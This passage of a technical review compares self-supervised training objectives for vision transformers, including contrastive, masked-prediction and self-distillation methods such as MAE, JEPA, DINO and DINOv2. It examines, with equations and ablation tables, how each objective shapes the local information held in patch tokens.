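The newer approach adds patch-level losses from the start, or near the end, of pretraining. *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025), a widely used example from Google DeepMind, starts from the loss of the earlier SigLIP. That loss turns the multiple-choice problem into a yes-or-no decision for every image-text pair, but it still works on image summaries. SigLIP 2 adds a text decoder that reads the unpooled patch tokens, writes captions and predicts the boxes that phrases refer to. For the last 20% of training, it also adds two self-distillation losses. One matches the student's summary of a small crop to the teacher's summary of the full image, and the other matches the student's tokens at masked patches to the teacher's.

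At the same model size and resolution, SigLIP 2 scored 41.8 mIoU with a linear probe on ADE20K, compared with 37.6 for SigLIP, and its depth error on indoor scenes was 0.493, compared with 0.576. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the local losses, because the training data changed too.

*TIPSv2* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled comparison of three ViT-L models trained on the same images. The first was trained with CLIP's loss alone, the second with an added loss on masked patches (iBOT), and the third with the paper's own variant (iBOT++), which also applies the patch loss to visible patches.

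| Training loss | Linear probe, ADE20K (mIoU) | Depth error, NYUv2 | Segmentation by text, PASCAL Context (mIoU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 35.7 | 0.571 | 4.3 |
| CLIP + iBOT | 41.3 | 0.458 | 8.0 |
| CLIP + iBOT++ | 42.8 | 0.434 | 22.9 |

The masked loss accounts for most of the gain in the linear probe and in depth estimation. Matching patches to words improves much more when visible patches have targets too. Cao and colleagues explain that with a loss on masked patches alone, visible tokens can hold anything that helps predict the masked patches. Image classification also improved, from 73.5% to 78.7% with a nearest-neighbor classifier, so local targets did not make the model lose global information in this experiment.

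Larger models do not always align patches with words better. The largest model in the original TIPS family, which already combined contrastive, self-distillation and masked losses, scored 11.4 mIoU at segmentation by text on PASCAL Context without the background class. A smaller model distilled from it scored 33.5. Local losses also differ in how well they align patches with words. On ADE20K, Cao and colleagues list 15.6 mIoU for SigLIP 2 and 24.7 for their own ViT-L. SCLIP reached 16.1 with the original CLIP ViT-B/16 and no further training, although it had the advantage of sliding a window over each image.

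*LeVLJEPA* (2026) takes a different route, dropping the negatives from image-text training, and reports stronger dense features than contrastive training gives.

### Is the local information destroyed or hidden?

In the first row of the table, the model trained with CLIP's loss alone reaches only 4.3 mIoU when text vectors label its patches, even though Cao and colleagues take the values of the last layer, as MaskCLIP does. A linear probe trained with labels reaches 35.7 on the same model's features. The benchmarks differ, but the gap is too wide for that to explain. The probe also receives the image summary alongside each patch, but the summary is identical for every patch, so it can't separate a chair from the floor beneath it. The patch tokens must therefore hold the category of their region in directions that a linear model can find but that the text vectors don't point to.

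*Perception Encoder* (2025), from Meta, reports that contrastive image-text training alone, at large scale and with careful tuning, produces strong features for detection, tracking and depth, but that these features are in the intermediate layers rather than at the output. In the comparison by Cao and colleagues, the largest such model scores 41.5 on ADE20K, and a version that Meta trained further for spatial tasks scores 49.3, close to DINOv2's 49.5.

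Contrastive training therefore doesn't make a ViT unfit for dense tasks. But image-level contrastive training doesn't keep the last layer's patch tokens readable, and it mixes enough information about the whole image into them that a token can match the image better than its own region.

Most of this evidence concerns categories, however. A token for a brick wall could keep "wall" and lose the pattern of the bricks without changing any segmentation score. Zohra and colleagues come closer to testing detail by matching regions to captions that differ in one attribute, such as color or material. Sparser attention helped on this task too. The weak high frequencies that Park and colleagues found in MoCo suggest that some finer texture may really be gone.

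## Masked prediction: what each patch must keep

Masked training hides part of an image and trains the network to predict the hidden part from the rest. The loss compares the prediction for each hidden patch with that patch's own target, whereas an image-level contrastive loss has no separate targets for patches. Visible patches usually have no target, so their tokens only need to hold information that helps predict the hidden patches around them. In normal use nothing is hidden, so every token is of the kind that usually had no target during training.

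### One training step

The best-known version is the masked autoencoder (MAE), from He, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*. For a photograph of 196 patches, one step runs like this:

1. Pick 147 patches (75%) at random and remove them.
2. Run the encoder, an ordinary ViT, on the 49 patches that remain.
3. Put a copy of one learned vector, the mask token, at each of the 147 empty positions. Add position embeddings to all 196 tokens, since the mask tokens would otherwise be identical.
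4. Run a small second transformer, the decoder, on the full set. It outputs 768 color values per patch.
5. Compare the outputs at the hidden positions with the true pixels.

With $\mathcal{M}$ for the set of hidden patches, $\mathbf{x}_i$ for the true color values of patch $i$ and $\hat{\mathbf{x}}_i$ for the predicted ones, the loss is the mean squared error

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{768\,|\mathcal{M}|}\sum_{i\in\mathcal{M}}\lVert\hat{\mathbf{x}}_i-\mathbf{x}_i\rVert^2$$

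After pretraining, users discard the decoder and run the encoder on complete images.

A simplified decoder shows what this loss demands of a visible token. Suppose the decoder is a single attention step, so that $\hat{\mathbf{x}}_i=\sum_j a_{ij}\mathbf{B}\mathbf{z}_j$, where $\mathbf{z}_j$ is the encoder's output for visible patch $j$, $a_{ij}$ is an attention weight and $\mathbf{B}$ is a learned matrix. With the weights held fixed,

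$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial\mathbf{z}_j} = \frac{2}{768\,|\mathcal{M}|}\,\mathbf{B}^\top\sum_{i\in\mathcal{M}}a_{ij}\,(\hat{\mathbf{x}}_i-\mathbf{x}_i)$$

Each visible token receives its own mix of errors, mostly from the hidden patches that attend to it. This rewards differences between tokens, because a token next to a hidden ear helps predict different content from one next to hidden grass. The pixels of patch $j$ itself don't appear in the sum, so they matter only for predicting other patches.

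The mask determines how far those clues must reach. When He and colleagues hid fewer patches, a linear probe on a ViT-L scored as low as 54.6% on ImageNet, compared with 73.5% at a masking ratio of 75%. Keeping one patch in every four on a regular grid made the task easier and the reconstructions sharper, but the probe's accuracy fell to 66.0%. *SimMIM* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) measured the average distance from a hidden pixel to the nearest visible one and got the best classification results when it was between 10 and 20 pixels. With shorter distances, the network can probably fill in the hidden pixels just by copying nearby colors.

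Other kinds of damage are less useful than hiding patches. *Beyond Masking* (Tian, Xie and colleagues, 2022) trained ViT-B models to restore damaged images, then fine-tuned them by training the whole network further on labels. Pretraining on masked images raised accuracy from 80.7% to 82.9%. Blurred images gave 81.8%, and images with weakened color gave 81.4%. When a patch is blurred or its color is weakened, a token can restore much of the patch from the patch's own pixels.

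### Where the decoding happens

SimMIM and BEiT (Bao, Dong and colleagues, 2021) have no separate decoder. Both give the encoder mask tokens at the input and read the prediction almost directly from its last layer.

| | MAE | SimMIM | BEiT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder input | visible patches only | visible patches and mask tokens | visible patches and mask tokens |
| Share hidden | 75% | 60% by default | about 40%, in blocks |
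| After the encoder | transformer decoder, 8 blocks by default | one linear layer | one softmax classifier |
| Target | pixels | pixels | one of 8,192 visual codes |
| Loss, on hidden patches | squared error | absolute error | cross-entropy |

In SimMIM and BEiT, the last encoder layers therefore have to turn context into a prediction, and users keep those layers after pretraining. This fits Park and colleagues' finding that SimMIM's probe accuracy drops toward the end of the network.

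He and colleagues tested how the decoder's depth affects the encoder. Increasing the decoder from one block to eight raised the encoder's linear-probe accuracy from 65.5% to 73.5%, while fine-tuned accuracy hardly changed, from 84.8% to 84.9%. They explain that the last layers of an autoencoder specialize in reconstruction, so a deeper decoder leaves the encoder's output more abstract. Feeding mask tokens to MAE's encoder as well as its decoder lowered linear-probe accuracy to 59.6%. They attribute the drop to a mismatch with real images, which contain no mask tokens. Their experiment can't rule out that the encoder also started to do some of the decoding.

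The decoder makes a large difference to results with linear probes, which are the relevant ones for anyone who reads frozen tokens. Xie and colleagues found that heavier prediction heads slightly lowered SimMIM's accuracy, from 82.8% to 82.5% with the heaviest, which seems to contradict this. But they measured accuracy after fine-tuning, which can repair the last layers, and they used Swin, a transformer that attends within windows.

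### Pixels or codes

The prediction target determines what information is worth keeping. Expected squared error is lowest when the model predicts the average of all the contents that the visible patches leave possible. If a hidden pixel is equally likely to be black (0) or white (1), predicting gray (0.5) gives an expected error of 0.25, while predicting either extreme gives 0.5. It therefore helps for a visible token to hold information about color, shading and edges that continue into hidden patches, but not texture unrelated to its surroundings. Xie and colleagues also hid an entire object, and the network filled the hole with background texture.

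BEiT predicts a coarser target, a code for each patch. A separate network, trained beforehand to compress images, assigns the code from a set of 8,192. A code carries at most 13 bits, while the 768 color values of a patch take up 6,144 bits at the usual 8 bits each. Bao and colleagues argue that predicting pixels wastes capacity on short-range dependencies and fine detail, and that codes summarize the detail.

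Whether the choice between codes and pixels matters seems to depend on the decoder. Without one, predicting codes works better. He and colleagues ran BEiT's official implementation with a ViT-L and got 85.2% accuracy after fine-tuning when the pretraining targets were codes, and 83.5% when they were pixels. In MAE, the same codes gave 85.7%, compared with 85.9% for pixels normalized within each patch. This is probably because MAE's decoder, which is discarded after pretraining, handles the fine detail, whereas BEiT's encoder has to handle it itself.

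Fine detail in the target still has some use. When He and colleagues reduced each target patch to its 96 largest principal components, which removes most of the fine variation, MAE's linear probe accuracy fell from 73.5% to 72.3%. Normalizing the pixels instead, which increases local contrast, raised it from 73.5% to 73.9%.

### Features from a teacher

A third kind of target is the token that another network produces for the hidden patch. *BEiT v2* (2022) is an intermediate case, because it predicts codes learned by distilling a teacher network. I-JEPA, from *Self-Supervised Learning from Images with a Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture* (2023), predicts a teacher network's features directly. V-JEPA, from *Revisiting Feature Prediction for Learning Visual Representations from Video* (2024), does the same for video.

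The student encoder $E_S$ processes the visible patches $\mathbf{x}_c$. The target encoder $E_T$ processes the whole image. A small predictor $P$ then receives the student's tokens and the position $\pi_i$ of a hidden patch, and predicts what the target encoder produced there:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{M}|}\sum_{i\in\mathcal{M}} d\big(P(E_S(\mathbf{x}_c),\pi_i),\ \mathrm{sg}[E_T(\mathbf{x})_i]\big)$$

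Here $d$ is a distance, and sg (stop-gradient) means that training does not adjust the target encoder to make the prediction easier. Without an asymmetry like this, both networks could output the same vector for every patch and the loss would be zero. *From Alignment to Prediction* (2026) describes the usual safeguards, the stop-gradient and a target encoder whose weights slowly follow the student's. *Mask What Matters* (2026), which applies V-JEPA's method to driving videos, adds a penalty that prevents the features from losing their variance.

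With latent targets, the student predicts embeddings instead of pixels. According to *EchoJEPA* (2026), this rewards stable semantic structure rather than fidelity to surface statistics. *Mask What Matters* lists the encoder's ability to ignore shadows and weather as an advantage. That helps a car recognize a pedestrian, but a patch's token may no longer show whether the patch was in shadow.

Latent targets also make tokens less specific to their locations in the image. The target encoder sees the whole image, so its token for a dog's ear may include the dog's breed. The student then has to predict the breed at that position, and the loss rewards this as much as predicting the ear's outline. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey, warns more generally that students inherit their teacher's biases.

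The teacher doesn't have to be strong, however. *Rethinking JEPA* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) first trains a video encoder to predict pixels, then freezes it and uses it as the teacher. The resulting students outperformed V-JEPA 2, a larger successor to V-JEPA, on frozen features, and even small, weak teachers produced good students. So the benefit of latent prediction can't come only from copying the semantics of a good teacher. But a student could score well on these benchmarks and still lack a local detail that its teacher ignored.

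ConMIM, from *Masked Image Modeling with Denoising Contrast* (2022), uses latent targets to train patch tokens to differ from one another. It applies InfoNCE within one image, so the student's token at a hidden position must match the teacher's token for that position better than it matches the teacher's tokens for the other 195 patches. Two patches of plain sky count as negatives for each other, so their tokens presumably have to encode position or very small differences to be distinguishable. After 800 epochs of pretraining, a fine-tuned ViT-B reached 83.7% on ImageNet, compared with 83.3% for MAE and 83.2% for BEiT. Fine-tuned accuracy doesn't measure whether the frozen tokens are more local.

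### Scoring the visible patches too

MAE, SimMIM and BEiT compute their loss only on hidden patches. With pixel targets, computing it on the whole image lowered SimMIM's fine-tuned accuracy from 82.8% to 81.7%, and He and colleagues report a drop of about half a point for MAE. The network can reproduce a visible patch by carrying its pixels forward from the input, which Xie and colleagues suspect wastes capacity.

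But both tests measured classification, and tokens could keep more of their own patch even if the classification score is lower. The reconstructions suggest that they do. With the usual loss, computed only on hidden patches, SimMIM's output for visible patches shows a severe checkerboard pattern, and MAE's output is also worse for visible patches than for hidden ones. When Xie and colleagues computed the loss over the whole image, the reconstructions looked better.

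With latent targets, copying is not enough. The student has only the visible patches, while the target encoder computed its token for the same patch from the complete image. Mur-Labadia, Muckley and colleagues (2026), in *V-JEPA 2.1*, use such a loss to improve the dense features of video models. *Human-JEPA* (2026) writes it as

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert\hat{\mathbf{z}}_{\text{msk}}-\mathrm{sg}[E_T(\mathbf{x})]_{\text{msk}}\rVert_1 + \lambda\,\lVert\hat{\mathbf{z}}_{\text{ctx}}-\mathrm{sg}[A(\mathbf{x})]_{\text{ctx}}\rVert_1$$

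where $\hat{\mathbf{z}}$ is the predictor's output, "msk" marks hidden positions and "ctx" visible ones, and $A$ is the network that supplies the targets for visible patches. *Human-JEPA* calls the second term the mechanism behind V-JEPA 2.1's dense features. That is plausible, but V-JEPA 2.1 also applies its loss at several intermediate layers, as TechTalks' *Why Meta’s V-JEPA 2.1 model is a massive step forward* (2026) explains, so the finished model can't show how much each change contributed.

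The controlled comparison by Cao and colleagues is better evidence, although it concerns image-text models trained with a self-distillation loss on patches. Extending that loss to visible patches mainly helped the models match patches to words and improved linear segmentation only a little.

TechTalks also writes that the visible loss forces the model to ground every token in its precise location. This is true only to the extent that the target token is itself local. In ordinary training, $A$ is the moving target encoder, so if the student's tokens become less local, the targets do too. *Human-JEPA* continues training an existing model and prevents this drift by using a frozen copy of the starting network as $A$.

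### What theory proves about attention

In experiments, Park and colleagues found query-dependent attention in masked models and collapsed attention in contrastive ones. *A Theoretical Analysis of Self-Supervised Learning for Vision Transformers* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2024) proves that gradient descent leads to these two outcomes in a simplified setting.

They assume that images come from several clusters, each with its own division of the grid of $P$ patches into areas. Every patch in an area contains the same fixed feature vector times the same random strength, and the vectors of different areas are orthogonal. One area per cluster is "global" and has on the order of $P^{\kappa_c}$ patches, with $\kappa_c$ between 0.5005 and 1. The others are "local", with on the order of $P^{\kappa_s}$ patches each and $\kappa_s$ between 0.001 and 0.5. The fur of an animal might be the global feature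 and the leaves behind it a local one. The imbalance between the global and local areas is called the "information gap".

$$\Delta = (1-\kappa_s) - 2(1-\kappa_c)$$

Take $P=10{,}000$, $\kappa_c=0.9$ and $\kappa_s=0.4$. The global area then has about 3,980 patches, each local area has about 40, and $\Delta=0.4$.

The network is a single attention head that outputs weighted averages of the patches' contents, with hidden patches set to zero. To reconstruct a hidden leaf patch, the network must attend to visible leaf patches. Training starts with uniform attention, so at first 40% of the leaf patch's attention goes to the fur and 0.4% to the leaves. Huang and colleagues prove that masked training corrects this in two phases when $\Delta$ is positive. First, the attention score between the leaf position and the fur feature falls sharply. Then the score for the leaf feature grows until nearly all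 attention is on visible leaves. When $\Delta$ is negative, the first phase is unnecessary. In both cases, each hidden patch ends up attending to its own area.

In contrastive training, the network averages its outputs over all patches, and the two views are two randomly masked copies of the image. If $A_m$ and $A'_m$ are the average attention that the two views give to area $m$, the similarity of the views is roughly $\sum_m A_m A'_m$. With two areas and evenly split attention, this is $0.5^2+0.5^2=0.5$. With all attention on one area, it is 1, whichever area that is. The global area starts with the most attention and therefore the largest gradient, so attention concentrates there. By the end of training, every patch attends almost only to the global area, wherever the patch is. This also happens when $\Delta$ is negative, for example with $\kappa_c=0.6$, where the global area has only about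 250 patches and a local area has 40.

The argument explains well why query-dependent attention doesn't help reduce a loss on the summary. But the model is far simpler than a real ViT. It has one layer and one head, with no MLP, no residual connection and fixed value vectors, so it lacks the routes by which a real patch token keeps its own content. All patches in an area are identical, so "local" here means a small region, and the theorem can't show whether a token keeps the details that distinguish its patch from similar ones nearby. The result for masked training also concerns the attention of hidden patches, which a complete image doesn't have.

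Huang and colleagues also tested real ViT-B/16 models. For each querying patch, they listed the coordinates of the ten patches with the highest attention, then measured how much these lists differed between queries. Over 152 images, attention was more diverse in the last layer of MAE than in the last layers of MoCo v3, DINO and DeiT, a ViT trained on class labels. This agrees with the theory, but the test measures only where attention goes, and MAE's last encoder layer plays a different role from the single layer in the proof.

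### Parts and whole objects

In *Understanding Self-Supervised Pretraining with Part-Aware Representation Learning*, Zhu, Qi and colleagues (2023) compared seven frozen ViT-B models on whole objects and on parts of objects. They describe masked training as part-to-part, because it predicts some parts of an object from others, and contrastive training as part-to-whole, because two crops with different parts must lead to the same summary.

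They also tested iBOT, which combines DINO's loss with a masked one, and CAE, a masked method that predicts both the visual codes of the hidden patches and the encoder's own representation of them. For segmentation, they trained a linear layer on the patch tokens of complete images. For retrieval, they cut a square around a labeled point, such as a bird's eye or tail, and used cosine similarity to search for other squares with the same part. For pose, they trained a linear layer to find people's joints.

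| Model | Objects, ADE20K (mIoU) | Parts, ADE20K (mIoU) | Bird parts, retrieval (AP) | Human pose (AP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT (labels) | 52.6 | 27.3 | 35.0 | 6.8 |
| MoCo v3 | 50.2 | 27.1 | 50.8 | 12.6 |
| DINO | 50.8 | 28.9 | 48.9 | 16.6 |
| BEiT | 28.6 | 18.6 | 27.9 | not tested |
| MAE | 41.0 | 26.3 | 28.5 | 23.6 |
| CAE | 47.4 | 28.4 | 58.0 | 17.5 |
| iBOT | 55.2 | 32.2 | 49.3 | 15.5 |

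AP is average precision, and higher is better throughout. MAE trails DeiT by 11.6 points on objects but by only 1.0 on parts. The pattern is weaker on the Pascal images, where MAE reaches 83% of DeiT's score on objects and 89% on parts. Masked training therefore seems to shift the balance toward parts, but BEiT's scores show that it doesn't guarantee good part features. Zhu and colleagues suggest that MAE and BEiT lag behind CAE because they predict only a hidden patch's pixels or code, not its encoded representation. This comparison can't confirm that explanation or rule it out, because the models are public checkpoints with different training recipes.

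The retrieval test measures how well a model represents part of an image in isolation, which limits its use for studying single tokens. Zhu and colleagues enlarged each square to 224 by 224 pixels, ran it through the network as its own image and used the summary vector. They did this because attention would otherwise mix other parts of the image into the tokens. Only the segmentation and pose tests use features from the full scene.

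They also looked at the projection network of contrastive methods, which users discard after training. For MoCo v3, retrieval scores for bird parts fell from 50.8 before the projection to 28.4 after it, while scores for whole objects on CIFAR-10, a set of small images, rose from 40.6 to 56.0. Much like MAE's decoder, the projection handles the processing most specific to the training loss, so the encoder can keep information that the loss would not preserve.

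### Why linear probes underrate masked models

In the ViT-B results that Xie and colleagues collected, SimMIM and BEiT both reach 56.7% on ImageNet with a linear probe, far below MoCo v3's 76.7% and DINO's 78.2%. After fine-tuning, SimMIM leads with 83.8%, followed by BEiT and MoCo v3 at 83.2% and DINO at 82.8%.

Masked training never builds a summary of the image. BEiT has an extra token like [CLS], but this token has no target because the loss is computed only at hidden patches. Zhu and colleagues compared a linear probe on the summary with an attentive probe, which learns which patch tokens to use. With the attentive probe, BEiT's score for classifying bird parts rose from 55.4% to 86.5%, and MAE's rose from 86.9% to 92.8%. The patch tokens therefore held information that the linear probe had missed.

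The missing summary can't fully explain these results, because MAE also does poorly at linear segmentation, which doesn't need a summary. The category information in MAE's patch tokens also seems to be in a form that a linear model can't extract. When He and colleagues unfroze only the MLP in the last block of a ViT-L, accuracy rose from 73.5% to 79.1%. An MLP can't move information between patches, so the gain must have come from information already in the tokens. Unfreezing the whole last block raised accuracy to 81.0%. MoCo v3 was more accurate than MAE with a linear probe, but less accurate once they tuned one or more blocks.

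MAE's weakness also depends on the property being tested. In the pose test, a single linear layer did better on MAE's features than on any other model's. But the patches MAE retrieved often matched the query in hue rather than meaning. Zhu and colleagues conclude that predicting colors leads to low- and middle-level features, which help locate a wrist but contain less information about what kind of object a patch belongs to.

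A patch token from a masked model may therefore encode a category even if a linear probe fails to find it or the token's nearest neighbors match only in color. A small nonlinear probe is a better test, provided that a control with scrambled labels shows it isn't just memorizing. If MAE's decoder reconstructs a visible patch poorly, that doesn't show that the token has lost the detail, because the training loss excluded the decoder's output for visible patches.

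## Self-distillation: from DINO to DINOv3

Self-distillation trains a student network to match a teacher whose weights are a slowly moving average of the student's. DINO applies this loss only to the [CLS] token, which summarizes the image, so its patch tokens have no targets. iBOT, DINOv2 and DINOv3 add a loss on masked patches, which gives patches their own targets. This produces some of the best frozen patch features available, but the balance between the two losses is unstable in long training runs of large models. The patch tokens become more like the [CLS] token, and segmentation gets worse.

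### One DINO step

Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021), in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, introduced DINO. In a typical setup, training on one photograph takes five steps:

1. Cut two large crops, which usually cover more than half of the photograph, and ten small ones, which cover less. Resize the large crops to 224 by 224 pixels and the small ones to 96 by 96, and change their colors and sharpness at random.
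2. Run all twelve crops through the student, but only the two large ones through the teacher.
3. Pass each final [CLS] token through a small projection network that outputs $K=65{,}536$ scores.
4. Turn the scores into probabilities with a softmax, and compare each of the teacher's two outputs with the student's outputs for the other eleven crops.
5. Adjust the student to reduce the loss, then move the teacher's weights slightly toward the student's.

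With $P_t$ and $P_s$ for the probabilities from teacher and student, $x_1$ and $x_2$ for the large crops and $V$ for all twelve, the loss is a sum of cross-entropies:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DINO}} = \sum_{x\in\{x_1,x_2\}}\ \sum_{\substack{x'\in V\\ x'\neq x}} H\big(P_t(x),P_s(x')\big), \qquad H(\mathbf{a},\mathbf{b}) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} a_k\log b_k$$

Twenty of the 22 comparisons match a small crop to a large one. The $K$ outputs act as categories that form during training rather than being defined in advance. The loss is low when different crops of one photograph fall into the same categories.

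The teacher's weights follow the rule $\theta_t \leftarrow \lambda\theta_t + (1-\lambda)\theta_s$, where $\lambda$ rises from 0.996 to 1 during training, so at the start each step mixes in 0.4% of the student's weights. DINO depends on this lag between teacher and student. With a nearest-neighbor classifier on ImageNet, a DINO model reached 72.8% accuracy with the moving average and 66.6% when the teacher was the student from the previous epoch. When the teacher was an exact copy of the current student, accuracy was 0.1%, no better than guessing. Caron and colleagues also found that the averaged teacher was more accurate than the student throughout training, so the student had a better model to match.

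### Centering and sharpening

DINO has no negatives, so both networks could minimize the loss by giving every photograph the same output. This collapse can take two forms: one category can receive all the probability, or all categories can receive equal shares. DINO prevents them with two operations on the teacher's scores $\mathbf{g}_t$:

$$P_t(x) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{\mathbf{g}_t(x)-\mathbf{c}}{\tau_t}\right)$$

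Centering subtracts $\mathbf{c}$, a running average of the teacher's scores over recent batches. Sharpening divides the result by a low temperature $\tau_t$, which rises from 0.04 to 0.07 early in training, while the student's temperature stays at 0.1.

Suppose the teacher scores two photographs on three categories, giving $(5,2,1)$ and $(5,1,2)$. Without centering, the first category scores highest for both photographs. Centering subtracts the average, $(5,\,1.5,\,1.5)$, which leaves $(0,\,0.5,\,-0.5)$ and $(0,\,-0.5,\,0.5)$, so the photographs now have different top categories. At a temperature of 1, each photograph's top category gets only 51% of the probability. Lowering the temperature to 0.07 raises this to 99.9%.

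Used alone, centering or sharpening causes the collapse that the other prevents. When Caron and colleagues removed centering, the entropy of the teacher's output fell to zero, which means that one category received all the probability. When they removed sharpening, the entropy rose to its maximum, $\log K$, which means that all $K$ categories received equal probability. Together, the two operations keep images distinguishable, but neither encourages differences between patches of the same image.

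### Small crops and object-shaped attention

DINO became famous for its attention maps. In the last layer, the attention from [CLS] often traces the outline of an object, although training uses no outlines or labels.

Matching small crops to large ones is a plausible explanation. A small crop may show only a dog's ear, while the target comes from a crop with most of the dog and some grass. To match the target, the student has to encode in [CLS] whatever can be predicted about the larger crop from the ear. In ImageNet photographs, which tend to center on one object, this is mostly the kind of dog, since an ear is little help in predicting the grass. [CLS] gets its content through attention, so attending to the dog's patches helps more than attending to the grass.

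To measure how well attention follows objects, Caron and colleagues compared [CLS] attention masks with the true object outlines in PASCAL VOC. Walmer and colleagues used the same kind of mask. Caron and colleagues give the share of attention kept in the masks as 60% in the main text and 80% in the appendix, but report the same scores in both. Besides DINO and the contrastive MoCo-v2, they tested BYOL, which like DINO matches a moving-average teacher without negatives, and SwAV, which matches the clusters assigned to different crops. All the models are ViT-S/16.

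| Training | Overlap of attention mask and object (IoU, %) |
|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 22.0 |
| Class labels | 27.3 |
| DINO | 45.9 |
| DINO without small crops | 45.1 |
| MoCo-v2 | 46.3 |
| SwAV | 46.8 |
| BYOL | 47.8 |

The self-supervised models do much better than the model trained on labels, which does only slightly better than an untrained one. Small crops can't be the main cause, because removing them lowers DINO's score by less than one point, and BYOL, whose standard recipe doesn't use them, does best. Matching different crops of one photograph could still explain the gap, since all the self-supervised methods in the table do this, and even two large crops show different parts of the object and its surroundings. Small crops matter much more for classification, where they raised DINO's linear-probe accuracy from 72.5% to 76.1%.

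These maps describe the attention of one token, and they may not show which patches the model used. Caron and colleagues also tested the patch tokens directly by tracking objects through the videos of the DAVIS benchmark. Each patch takes its label from the most similar patches in earlier frames, with no further training. DINO's ViT-S scored 69.9 with patches 8 pixels wide and 61.8 with 16-pixel patches. The same architecture trained on labels scored 66.0 with 8-pixel patches.

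The supervised model is much closer to DINO on this test than on the attention test, where it scored 23.7 and DINO scored 44.7 with 8-pixel patches. The supervised model's patch tokens evidently keep much spatial information that its [CLS] attention doesn't show. Halving the patch width also helped tracking about twice as much as replacing labels with DINO's loss. So DINO's attention maps are weak evidence that its objective makes individual patch tokens more local.

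### iBOT gives hidden patches a target

Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *iBOT*, kept DINO's loss on [CLS] and added one on masked patches. The student receives a large crop with some patches replaced by a mask token, and the teacher receives the same crop complete. A projection head turns each patch token into a probability distribution over categories, just as it does for [CLS]. With $\mathcal{M}$ for the set of masked positions,

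$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{iBOT}} = -\sum_{i\in\mathcal{M}}\sum_{k=1}^{K} P_t^{(i)}(k)\,\log P_s^{(i)}(k)$$

iBOT's image-level loss compares different crops, while its patch loss compares the same position in the same crop. Half the time iBOT masks nothing, and otherwise it masks 10% to 50% of the patches. The class token and the patch tokens share one projection head with 8,192 outputs, so a whole image and a patch can fall into the same category.

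The targets for masked patches are thus a teacher's features, and much of their content comes from the image-level loss. Zhou and colleagues showed this by removing losses from a ViT-S/16 and measuring ImageNet accuracy:

| Loss on [CLS] | Targets for masked patches | Linear probe (%) | Fine-tuned (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | moving teacher (iBOT) | 74.2 | 81.5 |
| yes | none (DINO) | 72.5 | 80.6 |
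| no | moving teacher | 29.8 | 79.4 |
| no | finished DINO model | 60.0 | 81.7 |

With the patch loss alone, a linear probe reaches 29.8%. Part of this drop may only reflect the lack of a trained summary, which also lowers linear scores for other masked models. But the model in the last row has no loss on [CLS] either, and its linear score is twice as high because its targets come from a finished DINO model. The patch loss spreads category information to individual positions, but it seems to depend on an image-level loss to create that information.

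With a linear layer on the frozen patch tokens of a ViT-B/16, iBOT scored 38.3 mIoU on ADE20K, compared with 34.5 for DINO and 27.4 for BEiT. The patches that iBOT assigns to one category with high confidence often show the same part, such as headlights or dogs' ears, or the same texture, such as stripes or curls.

Another test compared how well iBOT and DINO classify whole images from a few patch tokens. With [CLS], iBOT was only 0.9 points more accurate, but it led by 5.9 points with the average of the 56 patch tokens with the highest attention, and by 17.9 with the single highest one. iBOT's patch tokens may describe their own patches in more meaningful terms, since a clear view of a dog's ear can help identify the breed, or they may hold more information from the rest of the image. Classification accuracy can't distinguish these explanations, and someone who wants to know what the model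 represents about the ear needs the first to be true.

### What the patch loss adds in DINOv2

*DINOv2* (Oquab, Darcet and colleagues, 2023) combined the DINO and iBOT losses at a much larger scale, training a ViT-g with 1.1 billion parameters on 142 million images and distilling it into smaller models. Each training step adds the DINO loss, computed from the [CLS] tokens of different crops, to the iBOT loss, computed from masked patches. At this scale, separate projection heads worked better than a shared one, so [CLS] and patches no longer have a common set of categories. DINOv2 also replaces centering with Sinkhorn-Knopp, an iterative procedure that balances the use of the categories within a batch.

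A third term, called KoLeo, spreads the features of a batch apart. For $n$ feature vectors of length one,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KoLeo}} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\Big(\min_{j\neq i}\lVert\mathbf{x}_i-\mathbf{x}_j\rVert\Big)$$

so the loss is high when a vector has a very close neighbor.

Oquab and colleagues removed the KoLeo and masked-patch terms one at a time, in runs shorter than the final one:

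| Model | ImageNet, linear probe (%) | ADE20K, linear probe (mIoU) | Finding pictures of the same Oxford building (mAP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All losses | 85.8 | 47.1 | 63.9 |
| Without the patch loss | 85.3 | 44.2 | 64.3 |
| Without KoLeo | 85.3 | 47.2 | 55.6 |

The patch loss adds 2.9 points to segmentation and has little effect on the other tasks, so its contribution is specific to dense features. KoLeo instead improves retrieval by more than eight points and leaves segmentation unchanged. The gain from the patch loss is about the same size as the 3.8-point gap between DINO and iBOT. But the model still reaches 44.2 mIoU without the patch loss, so most of DINOv2's segmentation quality doesn't depend on it.

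The smaller DINOv2 models, which many people use, learned from a somewhat different loss. A frozen ViT-g serves as their teacher, the student's input has no masks, and the iBOT loss applies to the two large crops. Visible patches therefore have targets, which Cao and colleagues found very helpful for matching patches to words. A ViT-L distilled this way averaged 73.3 on segmentation benchmarks, compared with 72.2 for one trained from scratch and 73.4 for the teacher. Because of the different loss, a locality test on a distilled DINOv2 model doesn't directly measure the effect of masked self-distillation.

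### What else changed between DINO and DINOv2

On ADE20K, a linear layer scores 34.5 mIoU on DINO's ViT-B/16 and 49.5 on DINOv2's ViT-g. It is tempting to credit the new objective with these 15 points, but the ablations attribute only three or four of them to the patch loss. Nearly everything else changed as well:

| | DINO | DINOv2 | DINOv3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest ViT | 85 million parameters | 1.1 billion | 6.7 billion |
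| Images | 1.3 million (ImageNet) | 142 million | about 1.7 billion, plus smaller sets |
| Patch width | 16 or 8 pixels | 14 pixels | 16 pixels |
| Losses | [CLS] | [CLS], masked patches, KoLeo | the same, then Gram anchoring |
| Position embeddings | learned | learned | rotary |
| Register tokens | none | none at first, 4 in a later version | 4 |

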